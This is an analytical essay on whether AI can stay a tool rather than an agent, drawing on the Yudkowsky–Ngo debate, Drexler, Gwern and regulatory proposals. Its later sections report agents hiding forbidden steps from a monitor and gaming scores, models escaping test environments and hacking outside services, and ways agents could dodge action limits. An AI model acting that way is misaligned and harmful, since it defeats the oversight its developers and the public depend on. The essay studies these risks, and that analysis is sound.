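MONA, the counterfactual oracle and LawZero's predictor all give up some usefulness for safety. A system that gives up too much may be safe only because it can't do anything important. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if someone could save the world with a rock, he could build them "a very safe rock". Tool AI avoids this problem only if a system can do something important without the kind of planning that finds dangerous strategies.

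### How much a tool would have to do

Yudkowsky judged an AI's usefulness by whether it could be used to perform a world-saving pivotal act. He expected that once developers could build AI with broad human-level ability and scale it up, only a few organisations would have it for, at best, three months to two years. After that, too many people would have code that could destroy the world if they ran it with enough computing power. One of the first few organisations would have to use its AI to prevent this. He thought doing so would take superhuman ability, because if people could do it unaided they could do it now, and he knew of no such act.

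Ngo agreed to argue in these terms, but objected that doing so means assuming doom is the default outcome. He expected the first very capable systems to create great wealth and useful scientific advances, and he expected the world by then to take the danger more seriously than it did in 2021.

Suppose a tool makes safety researchers twice as productive. It could help a great deal if the danger grows slowly and governments are already restricting the riskiest projects. But if safety depends on one enormous feat within two years, doing four years' research in that time may not be enough. The dilemma is therefore most serious for people who accept Yudkowsky's view of the deadline.

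### Whether science requires agency

Ngo thought an AI could be much better than people at understanding the world and much worse at pursuing goals in it. By "agency" he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. He gave several reasons for thinking that science needs less of it than people suppose:

- Evolution shaped human brains for things like taking over a tribe, and hardly at all for science. Matching Einstein at science should therefore be easier than reaching the same level at taking over the world.
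- Genes pass on very little of what a parent knows, so each child has to learn about the world afresh. This pushed people to become good at unfamiliar tasks. Neural networks don't face the same limit.
- People's ancestors had to run around all day staying alive, while developers can train an AI by having it answer questions.

He also pointed to GPT-3, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Chess is another encouraging case, since programs with no goals outside the game easily beat people at it.

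Yudkowsky accepted the point about genes and broadly agreed that science is the easier thing to build. But he replied that people overestimate how far they can push an AI's scientific ability without also giving it the ability to take over the world, because they don't know what the two have in common. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars very well, which also brings it very close to driving blue ones, whether or not its developers want that. They might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't expect it to lack the ability. As evidence, he noted that people design cars even though the human brain has no "Car Design Cortex" the way it has a visual cortex.

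The comparison assumes much of what it needs to prove. A car's colour has no effect on driving it, but other differences between vehicles do matter. Someone who has learned to drive a car can also manage a van, but will struggle with an articulated lorry and has learned little about sailing. We would need to know whether seeking power differs from doing science as little as a blue car differs from a red one, or as much as a boat differs from a car. Ngo made a related point, that people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this bias also exists, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any mind that could see could also hear.

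Shah later reused the car example to question Yudkowsky's argument that good behaviour learned on safe, easy tasks might not carry over to powerful ones. He said Yudkowsky would rightly reject the claim that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Shah suggested that if skill carries over, good behaviour might too. Yudkowsky replied that he expected skill at reaching outcomes to carry over but not willingness to accept correction, partly because plans that overcome obstacles also tend to overcome people who interfere.

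### From proofs to experiments

The two men made more progress when they discussed particular kinds of research. Yudkowsky was most hopeful about proving theorems. He imagined a case in which a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory, would somehow save the world. Developers might then train a fairly shallow system that had memorised many patterns from practice proofs, and add a search like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Mathematicians do pursue goals, since they prove smaller results on the way to larger ones, but the search could direct this work without the system ever reflecting on itself. Yudkowsky said that if anyone found a pivotal act that consisted entirely of such a proof, he would switch to working on it at once.

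Explaining data requires an AI to form hypotheses about the real world. An AI given fifty years of river measurements, for instance, has to work out what causes floods, and the causes may include the actions of farmers and builders. Ngo thought such an AI could still have very little self-awareness. He contrasted video from a body's eyes with a file of results from a particle collider. Yudkowsky called this kind of science "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", provided the AI had no influence on the observations. He added that training might accidentally produce a system capable of active science, and that he knew of no pivotal act that needed only the safer kind.

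To design an experiment, the AI also has to choose actions for what they will reveal. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have either of two diseases. A test that identifies the right disease with probability $p$, whichever it is, supplies on average

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

A blood test that is right 90% of the time gives about 0.53 bits of information, and a temperature reading that is right 60% of the time gives about 0.03. A program that recommends the blood test for this reason is using Karnofsky's formula with information as the score. If the program could consider every possible action, withholding treatment to see how the disease develops might score higher than either test.

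Ngo thought that influence on the world was a matter of degree, and that a good scientist needs much less of it than a chief executive. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of influence matters less than the machinery required to have any. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century to make one mRNA vaccine isn't very different from asking them to make a vast number.

Ngo's candidate for a pivotal act was a breakthrough in alignment research, which he considered a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky thought such research was more dangerous than designing nanomachines because it seemed to involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. An AI that can write AI code could help build its successor, and one that can model human psychology could manipulate the people checking its work. People also have to understand and judge the results of alignment research,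 whereas a computer can check a formal proof.

This ordering seems sound, because at each step the AI has to represent more of the world, including the people in it, and choose more of what happens there. But the ordering ranks tasks by how much planning they require, and a task that requires little planning may still be given to a system capable of much more.

### Where the argument starts to hold

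Ngo returned to the problem in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, where Wentworth argues that most plans that would cure cancer gather resources in unfriendly ways. Ngo replaced curing cancer with other tasks in the same argument and asked which tasks it worked for.

| Task | Ngo's view of the argument |
|---|---|
| Beat a chess grandmaster | Clearly fails |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely fails |
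| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably fails |
| Found a billion-dollar company, cure cancer, found a ten-trillion-dollar company, take over the USA, or solve alignment | Undecided |
| Take over the galaxy | Holds, for the sake of discussion |

The argument has the same form every time, so its form can't explain why it would fail for chess and hold for cancer. Ngo didn't understand the intuitions Yudkowsky used to decide where to draw the line, but he found it suspicious that the tasks beyond it were ones Einstein can do and most people can't.

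Some commenters thought the argument held even for chess if the AI was powerful enough. One imagined an oracle that looks for the plan most likely to beat the grandmaster and allows for the risk that its user will have a heart attack or play the moves wrongly. Its plan is for the user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that someone knows about his affair and deliberately loses. Ngo replied that everyone agrees an arbitrarily powerful optimiser is dangerous. He wanted to know what people could do safely with an AI they could actually build.

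Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system can probably solve it. Founding a billion-dollar company is also hard, but it requires constant interaction with the outside world. Ngo thought this made sense, but questioned why the danger should begin at that particular level of difficulty rather than with tasks half as hard or ten times as hard.

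One commenter argued that an AI becomes dangerous when it can think of betraying its creators. A very good stock-trading algorithm might make a billion dollars without reaching that point. But if a company has to sell a real product against established competitors, its AI must work out how to outwit them, and it could then easily realise that it could outwit people in general. The commenter conceded that an AI might realise this and still be too weak to succeed.

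This seems the most useful of the replies because developers could check whether doing well at a task requires predicting and countering other people, rather than rely on a general scale of difficulty. By that standard, writing the poem is riskier than working on the Riemann hypothesis, because an AI rewarded when critics rave about its poem has a reason to study critics, whereas persuading people can't change whether the hypothesis is true.

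Ngo described agency as roughly a comparative advantage at tasks like taking over the world. He argued that humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis because human intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. He hoped that the first AIs to do groundbreaking science would have the opposite bias, and so could do that science before they could take over the world. Another commenter doubted the comparison because people never made the Riemann hypothesis their main goal. A fair test, the commenter argued, would compare how fast humanity could solve the hypothesis with how fast it could take over the world, if everyone were pursuing the goal in each case.

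Ngo suggested that training could bias an AI toward solving alignment and away from killing everyone, but such an AI might still be good enough to do both. He accepted that his reasoning would stop being useful once systems became general enough, and he called it an open question whether solving alignment is harder than killing everyone. A commenter thought killing everyone should be easy, because people need digestible food and survive only within narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and air composition. If so, that is a bigger problem for plans that rely on a system being too weak to do harm than for Ngo's suggestion, which relies on training.

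### Narrow help with neural networks

Shah's proposed assistants for inspecting and testing neural networks would do narrower work. They might label a part of a network with a short phrase, a picture of the concept it responds to, or a whole paragraph if the concept is new to people. People could then use the labels to trace how the parts work together. Shah thought the assistants would mainly need extensive knowledge of how activity inside a network corresponds to human concepts, and would not need general or consequentialist reasoning.

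These jobs do fairly well on the scale from proofs to experiments. The assistant does run experiments, but on a network inside a computer. Searching for inputs that cause misbehaviour is real optimisation, but the search covers only what someone might type into one system. Its designers can keep it within that limit, and they have no similar way to limit a search for flood plans.

When Shah mentioned literature reviews as a further use, Yudkowsky replied that if better literature reviews could save the world, people should already be spending at least $50 million on having humans write them. This is a good test for any proposal to use very advanced AI for something modest, though it is a little too strict, because a job that isn't worth a human researcher's wages may be worth doing once it costs almost nothing. On understanding networks, Yudkowsky said he had many ideas of his own. If someone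 could test 60 of them and the usual 5% worked, that would yield three, but he still expected the world to end.

Shah suspected that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI would improve. Shah expected AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to the kind of planning Yudkowsky feared, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, there should be a long period when assistants are useful but their planning is still weak.

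### The mathematics of 2026

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing about mathematics, and their views on it can now be tested against real results. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that they cover 372 groups of results and came from about 4,000 problems. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes this as a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the third task on Ngo's list.

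Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told *Scientific American* nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Despite the word "agent", the system is close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, because it only returns a document. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial service, and the model presumably spent much of that time choosing what to try next. Yudkowsky had thought a system might do this in mathematics without becoming dangerous.

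The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists the zeta function result among those that didn't follow the usual procedure, and adds that people edited the text to make it more readable. OpenAI's best-known claim is even further from a single question and answer. According to Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the company put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in September, to determine whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. They took about 88 hours to produce a proposed solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Even if the proof is correct, it is better evidence of what a large organisation of agents can do than of what a tool can do.

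It is still uncertain how many of the October results are correct. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat claims about solving problems with one prompt and one agent as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The total in that title is lower because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. It also revised 14 others.

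The errors matter less in proofs than elsewhere. If each group of results settles one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems it tried. A flood planner with that record would be useless, but a failed proof does no harm, and a proof checker can reject it without anyone having to understand it.

Solving a hard problem doesn't guarantee that people can understand the solution. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Yudkowsky hoped for a pivotal act made of theorems, but he specified that nobody would need the theorems explained. A tool's users usually do need an explanation, because they have to decide what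 to do with the answer.

The red-car argument depends on what else the model can do. Ngo had in mind a system that understood mathematics more deeply than people but perhaps understood nothing else. OpenAI calls its model an internal frontier model and plans to test its most advanced models on other sciences too. If the model is as general as that suggests, OpenAI made a system that is superb at mathematics by building one with many other abilities, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. The release is good evidence that people can use AI as a tool for hard mathematics, but it gives little reason to think that the AI would be harmless in another role.

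### Alignment research with a score to improve

In alignment research, agents have done the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults of language models to fix, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, and each repeated the same cycle for up to 48 hours:

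1. It reads a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of the other agents' results, and searches the web.
2. It chooses a new training method and describes it in a short paper, before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules, for example by using data from the tests.
4. The agent trains a small language model with the method for about half an hour.
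5. A separate program scores the trained model on several tests, and the agent tries again.

The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

A method that raises a model's score from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to a perfect 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the share of the gap closed on each of the $n$ tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the $n$th root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by fixing a fault in one setting and ignoring it in the rest.

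For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method and covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours of work on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the safety researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

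These agents wrote code, ran it and trained other AI systems, so their success doesn't show that a tool would have been enough. A tool could have proposed the same methods, but people would have had to run about 150 of them for each fault. If reading and starting each method took a person 20 minutes, the work would take 50 hours and cost $7,500 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training.

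Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, a small example of why people worry about systems that search for high scores. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and some hid a forbidden step, such as using test data, from the monitor. A person running a tool's proposals could miss a hidden step just as easily.

The results support Shah's view that AI can help with alignment without planning anything like a pivotal act, although the help came from a general-purpose agent rather than the narrow systems he had hoped for. They also make Yudkowsky's 60 untested ideas seem much less of an obstacle. But people chose the faults and supplied the tests. Chen and colleagues think this makes the work comparatively safe to automate, because fixed tests decide whether a method succeeds.

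Much of alignment research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some important alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that a new AI was safe when it was not. The argument does not depend on sabotage, so it applies even to a tool with no aims.

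### Open-ended research

Another experiment tested agents on research with no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the main question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credits for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups as they would conference submissions.

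The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They spent less than half of the money. A rerun of one question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went similarly.

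Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with more papers and newer models. For now, the study shows that agents that can do difficult technical work may still be poor at deciding what work is worth doing.

That is partly what Ngo described in 2021. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days that understands its data very well but forgets what it is doing if it runs for a week or a month. The agents in this study drifted from their instructions, ignoring rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Yudkowsky had warned against relying on an AI to fail at tasks longer than those it was trained on. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (pieces of words) and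 then handled about 4,000.

A person using a tool can supply the judgement that an agent lacks, so an agent's failure doesn't show that a tool would fail too. In the study, for example, the agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents added caveats and carried on. A researcher who read the same reviews on the second day might have started again with better data.

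## Whether tools become agents, and proposals to allow only tools

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people who begin with tools will keep turning them into agents, because agents cost less than paying people to act on a tool's proposals and because agents learn better. In the alignment experiments, for example, running the agents cost much less than paying people to try out a tool's proposals would have.

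### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's argument about cost rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only some steps get faster. If people take up a share $h$ of the time at the start, and the machine's steps become $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{s}}$$

This can't exceed $1/h$, however large $s$ becomes. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a high-speed trading program accounts for half the delay in its decisions, so no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast.

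The law also means that a human check takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose an insurer takes 100 minutes to settle a claim, 90 for the software and 10 for a clerk who checks the result. Dropping the check would save a tenth of the time. Then an upgrade cuts the software's part to one minute, while the clerk still takes 10. The claim now takes 11 minutes, and dropping the check would make the process 11 times faster.

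People can also come to make worse decisions than their tools. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with a program's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players, who were often not grandmasters, picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The experiments in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone provide similar evidence.

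Gwern adds that advice is usually a substitute for what customers want. A driver who asks for directions, for example, would rather be at her destination. He therefore expects buyers and armies to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. He grants that laws and the fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the shift to agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them would remain.

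### Learning by choosing

Gwern's claim about learning is less obvious and, if it is right, worse for tools. A tool that was merely slower to use might still give better answers than an agent. Gwern thinks it would give worse ones, because a system learns more when it can choose what to learn from. He counts many kinds of choice as actions:

- **While computing an answer:** which parts of the input to concentrate on, and how long to keep working
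- **During training:** which examples to study next, and how far to adjust the network after each one
- **When gathering data:** which new examples to request
- **In designing the network:** its size, structure and settings
- **In the outside world:** which experiments to run

For instance, a program learning to recognise pets from 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat will learn faster if it can request more pictures of cats.

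On some simple problems, a learner that receives random examples needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$, while one that chooses its examples needs a number proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Suppose an engineer is looking for a blockage in a pipe 1,024 metres long and can test whether water reaches any given point. Locating the blockage to within a metre will take her about 2,000 tests, on average, if she picks points at random, but only 10 if she always tests the middle of the stretch still in doubt.

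Some skills are almost impossible to learn from random examples. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes. An arm that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can improve. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the records didn't contain.

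Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It applies to the best possible agent, and doesn't show that an actual agent will hold back when it should.

Most of the choices on Gwern's list take effect only inside the computer. Language models constantly choose which parts of a text to focus on, yet people can use them as tools in Karnofsky's sense, because they can print an answer and stop. AlphaGo played against itself on a simulated board. These examples show that a good tool will make many choices internally, but not that it must act on the world.

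The argument is stronger when the missing data can come only from the real world. Even then, a tool can suggest which point on the pipe to test next and leave the test to the engineer. She can run ten tests by hand but not ten million, so the claim about learning depends partly on the claim about cost.

A tool's answers also change the world it makes predictions about. A route planner that sends every driver down the same back street can make them all late. By Gwern's reasoning, the planner would do better if it could predict its own effect on traffic, and better still if it controlled the traffic lights.

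### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed the main alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects general ability to come from "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task with limited resources. Together they could do anything a single general agent could. One service would develop new ones, so AI could improve quickly without any system rewriting itself.

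Drexler claims that a narrow task can make a system safe even when its knowledge is broad, unlike a route planner, which is safe partly because its knowledge is limited to roads. His example is a translation service, which might draw on superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry but would still take in one text, produce another and stop. If its developers reward quality and efficiency, any effort it spends on something else is wasted.

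Some of the services he describes would be agents rather than tools, but with limited jobs, such as driving a car. He objects to putting every ability into one agent with one overall goal.

Drexler applies this to curing cancer, the task that Wentworth later used in his argument about counting plans. Soares had warned that a superintelligent system given this task might steal resources, build robotic laboratories at the expense of the living world and kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody would develop cancer research as a single task. Different systems would model cells, run experiments and criticise proposals, while people allocated money and approved clinical trials, as the law already requires. No single search would then cover every possible way of curing cancer.

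He also addresses the problem of slow approval. He expects people to hand over control of what he calls tactical decisions, such as launching a defensive missile, where speed matters. In strategic decisions, quality matters more. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can choose from a short list or approve responses in advance. If a town takes five years to build a dam and spends one of those 60 months reviewing the plan, the review takes less than 2% of the time. By Amdahl's law, skipping it would barely speed up the project, so the town has very little reason to do so.

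Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) accepts that services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before one system can do nearly everything. But Ngo saw a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, and the weaker each one is, the harder it is to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent. He raised several more specific problems:

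- **Dividing the work.** While writing his comments, Ngo kept an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revised it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. Networks that learned a whole task at once were already outperforming systems that people had divided into parts.
- **Duplication.** Many services would need the same abilities, so it would be cheaper to merge them.
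- **Coordination.** Something has to decide which services to use and check on their progress, perhaps for years. That system would need broad knowledge and superhuman planning, and would look a lot like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.
- **Redundant managers.** If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep her. It may then give the combined system an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value.

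According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that a company run like this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. The example also weakens Drexler's answer about strategy, because he expected senior people to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removed them, and shareholders can remove a chief executive. The argument about speed doesn't apply to the engineer, because the dam has a long timetable, but a council could still remove her if it thought her changes made the AI's plans worse.

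Others have questioned whether services would satisfy everyone who might want an agent. Services may work as well as agents in the productive economy, but someone who just wants more money has a use for an agent that earns it without supervision. Drexler had named money-maximising agents as a particularly difficult case.

He thought there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people would probably build general agents unless somebody actively prevented it. He hoped that very capable services would come first and help people manage the agents that followed.

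### How the predictions have fared

Karnofsky argued in 2012 that people should, by default, expect general AI to work as a tool. For a while this looked like a good forecast. The chatbots of 2023 could discuss almost any subject, and most did nothing but reply. One person who compared the old predictions that year was tempted to call the result a draw, because AI had turned out far more general than the tool side had expected and far less agent-like than its opponents expected.

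Others in 2023 thought Gwern was already being proved right, because developers were hurrying to connect language models to software that could act. One of them said they would admit to having been very wrong if, in five years, the most general systems were still essentially autocomplete, couldn't carry out long series of actions without people, and had stayed that way without any agreement to slow down.

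This was settled in less than five years. By 2026, agents were doing research for days at a time, and Claude Code by default no longer asked permission for most of its actions. Its users had already been approving nearly every request, which is close to the decline in human control that Gwern predicted. Programming is a favourable case for his prediction, since many of the steps are quick and a company can usually reverse a bad one. There is much less evidence from those years about decisions like the dam.

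The evidence for his claim about learning is more mixed. Language models became general largely by predicting fixed collections of text. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), a review of his own report, says they show that systems can learn "without striving and acting". But Gwern, who had regarded the danger of agents arising inside tools as mostly theoretical, changed his mind when he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent. Developers have since added a good deal of training on results, so today's systems have learned in both ways.

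Drexler had imagined specialised systems supplying specialised services, but he acknowledged that one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He judged that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complicated. He also concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that they seemed likely to be developed. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a well-organised group of systems with limited tasks.

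Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate finding the best action from carrying it out. This point matters more now than in 2012 because companies sell the same model both as a chatbot that answers and as an agent that acts. But the separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent.

### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training afterwards. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, although smaller ones continued.

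OpenAI said it responded by immediately pausing its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code. In effect, this briefly removed part of what made them agents. The company also said that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main security document, and that other leading developers faced scrutiny over similar escapes during testing.

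The incident is a real case in which harm occurred before there was any plan to review. Even an engineer who carefully read the models' final answers would have seen them only after the break-in. A model that could only print text might have described the same attack, but a person would have had to carry it out. On this point the tool's defenders have the stronger argument, though the incident provides no evidence about how often people would approve a dangerous plan that looked sensible.

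In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October.

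Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. The company repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

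The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research described several new weaknesses on 22 October, from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they hadn't verified this. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

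OpenAI therefore responded to agents that escaped by building stronger containment rather than going back to tools. Its quick return to agents doesn't prove that commercial pressure was the cause, since the repairs may have been good. But Gwern's argument would lead us to expect a quick return from a company that had just learned how expensive agents can be.

### Rules that would keep AI as tools

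If companies won't keep AI as a tool voluntarily, governments could require it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, proposes this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger lies in combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Governments would use limits on computing power and strict legal liability to stop companies from building systems with all three. Systems that lack one of the three would face lighter rules, so companies could still build a powerful general tool, or a self-driving car, which acts by itself but can't do much besides drive.

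Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, has campaigned for the same division between tools and uncontrollable general AI. He favours safety standards like those for medicines, which would require a company to show that it could control a system before releasing it. He expects useful tools to pass, and superhuman general agents to fail until somebody learns how to control them.

Cohen and colleagues make a narrower proposal, which Osogami describes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025). They would prohibit dangerously capable "long-term planning agents", which are systems that plan over long periods far better than people can. The only specific test they suggest for dangerous capability is the amount of computing used in training.

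Existing law uses a similar measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and then places extra duties on its provider. A common estimate multiplies the number of adjustable values in a model by the number of tokens it learned from, and then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion values that learned from about 15 trillion tokens, this gives

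$$6 \times (405 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

Llama is therefore over the limit. But a regulator can't determine from this calculation whether Llama is a tool or an agent, because training it took the same computing power whether somebody uses it to answer questions or to run a business.

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, objects that training is also the wrong place to look for danger. Many agents get much of their ability from the computation they do while running, which is hard to measure because one run can reuse results saved from another, several agents can share a task, and some systems keep learning during use.

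He would regulate how many actions a system can take in a row without supervision. He argues that people can spot and remove harmful individual actions, and that combining a few actions adds little risk, but that nobody can be confident about thousands or millions of actions that a system has chosen to work together. Longer sequences are riskier even if the system isn't scheming. For example, if each action had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, ten actions would carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000, while a million would carry a risk of about 63%.

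In the simplest version of his rule, regulators could allow sequences of up to $T$ actions once they know that sequences of up to $T-1$ have very low risk. If the limit started at zero, only tools would be legal at first. Regulators could then raise it as evidence accumulated, much as Karnofsky expected people to drop steps of the review that had proved reliable.

### When a few lines of code make an agent

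A rule about which models a company may release can't easily deal with Tallinn's loop, since the model is the same before and after someone adds the loop. Osogami's measure handles the loop better, because adding it immediately raises the number of unsupervised actions. A regulator would have to inspect the whole system while it runs. The most useful evidence would be a log of what the system did between human decisions and a list of the accounts, money and machines it could access.

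A company that sells access to a model could keep such logs and watch for customers who query it in a loop, but someone running a copy at home could choose not to keep them. The rule would therefore restrain large companies more than the reckless individual Tallinn had in mind.

Even an honest company would have trouble counting its system's actions. Osogami's definition of an action includes both moving a robot's arm and uttering a single word, so a chatbot could exceed a ten-action limit within one sentence. If the regulator instead counts a whole message as one action, then "run this program" is also one action, and the program might send a million emails. A workable rule would have to count effects outside the system, but Osogami prefers to count actions partly because effects in an open-ended world are hard to observe.

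It is also unclear when a sequence ends. An agent that must stop after ten actions could leave instructions for its next run or pass the job to another agent. Osogami raises this problem with measuring computation, but it applies equally to his own measure. The problem is not only theoretical, since agents have already found ways across OpenAI's barriers. If a person's approval resets the count, a company can comply even when the user clicks "accept" every ten actions without reading.

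Raising the limit safely would take a great deal of evidence. Regulators who wanted 95% confidence that fewer than one sequence in a million ends in disaster would need about three million trials without a disaster at each new length. Even then, the trials could miss a dangerous agent, such as one that waits until its eleventh action to misbehave when the tests stop at ten. Osogami warns that an agent may also recognise a test and behave well, or wait until a particular date to misbehave.

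Developers in other countries could also ignore a national rule. In his reply to Drexler, Ngo advised against relying on global coordination to prevent people from building agents with unlimited goals, because people are generally bad at coordinating. In Drexler's model, AI services could make surveillance and agreements easier if governments want them, but neither man thought that technology could replace that political will.

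The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the need for a ban. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool and argue that people can and should remain in control of it, without drastic intervention. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and more and more human work to consist of supervising it. They would forbid very little and prefer to make society better at withstanding failures. They think restrictions meant to keep powerful AI from most people would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power.

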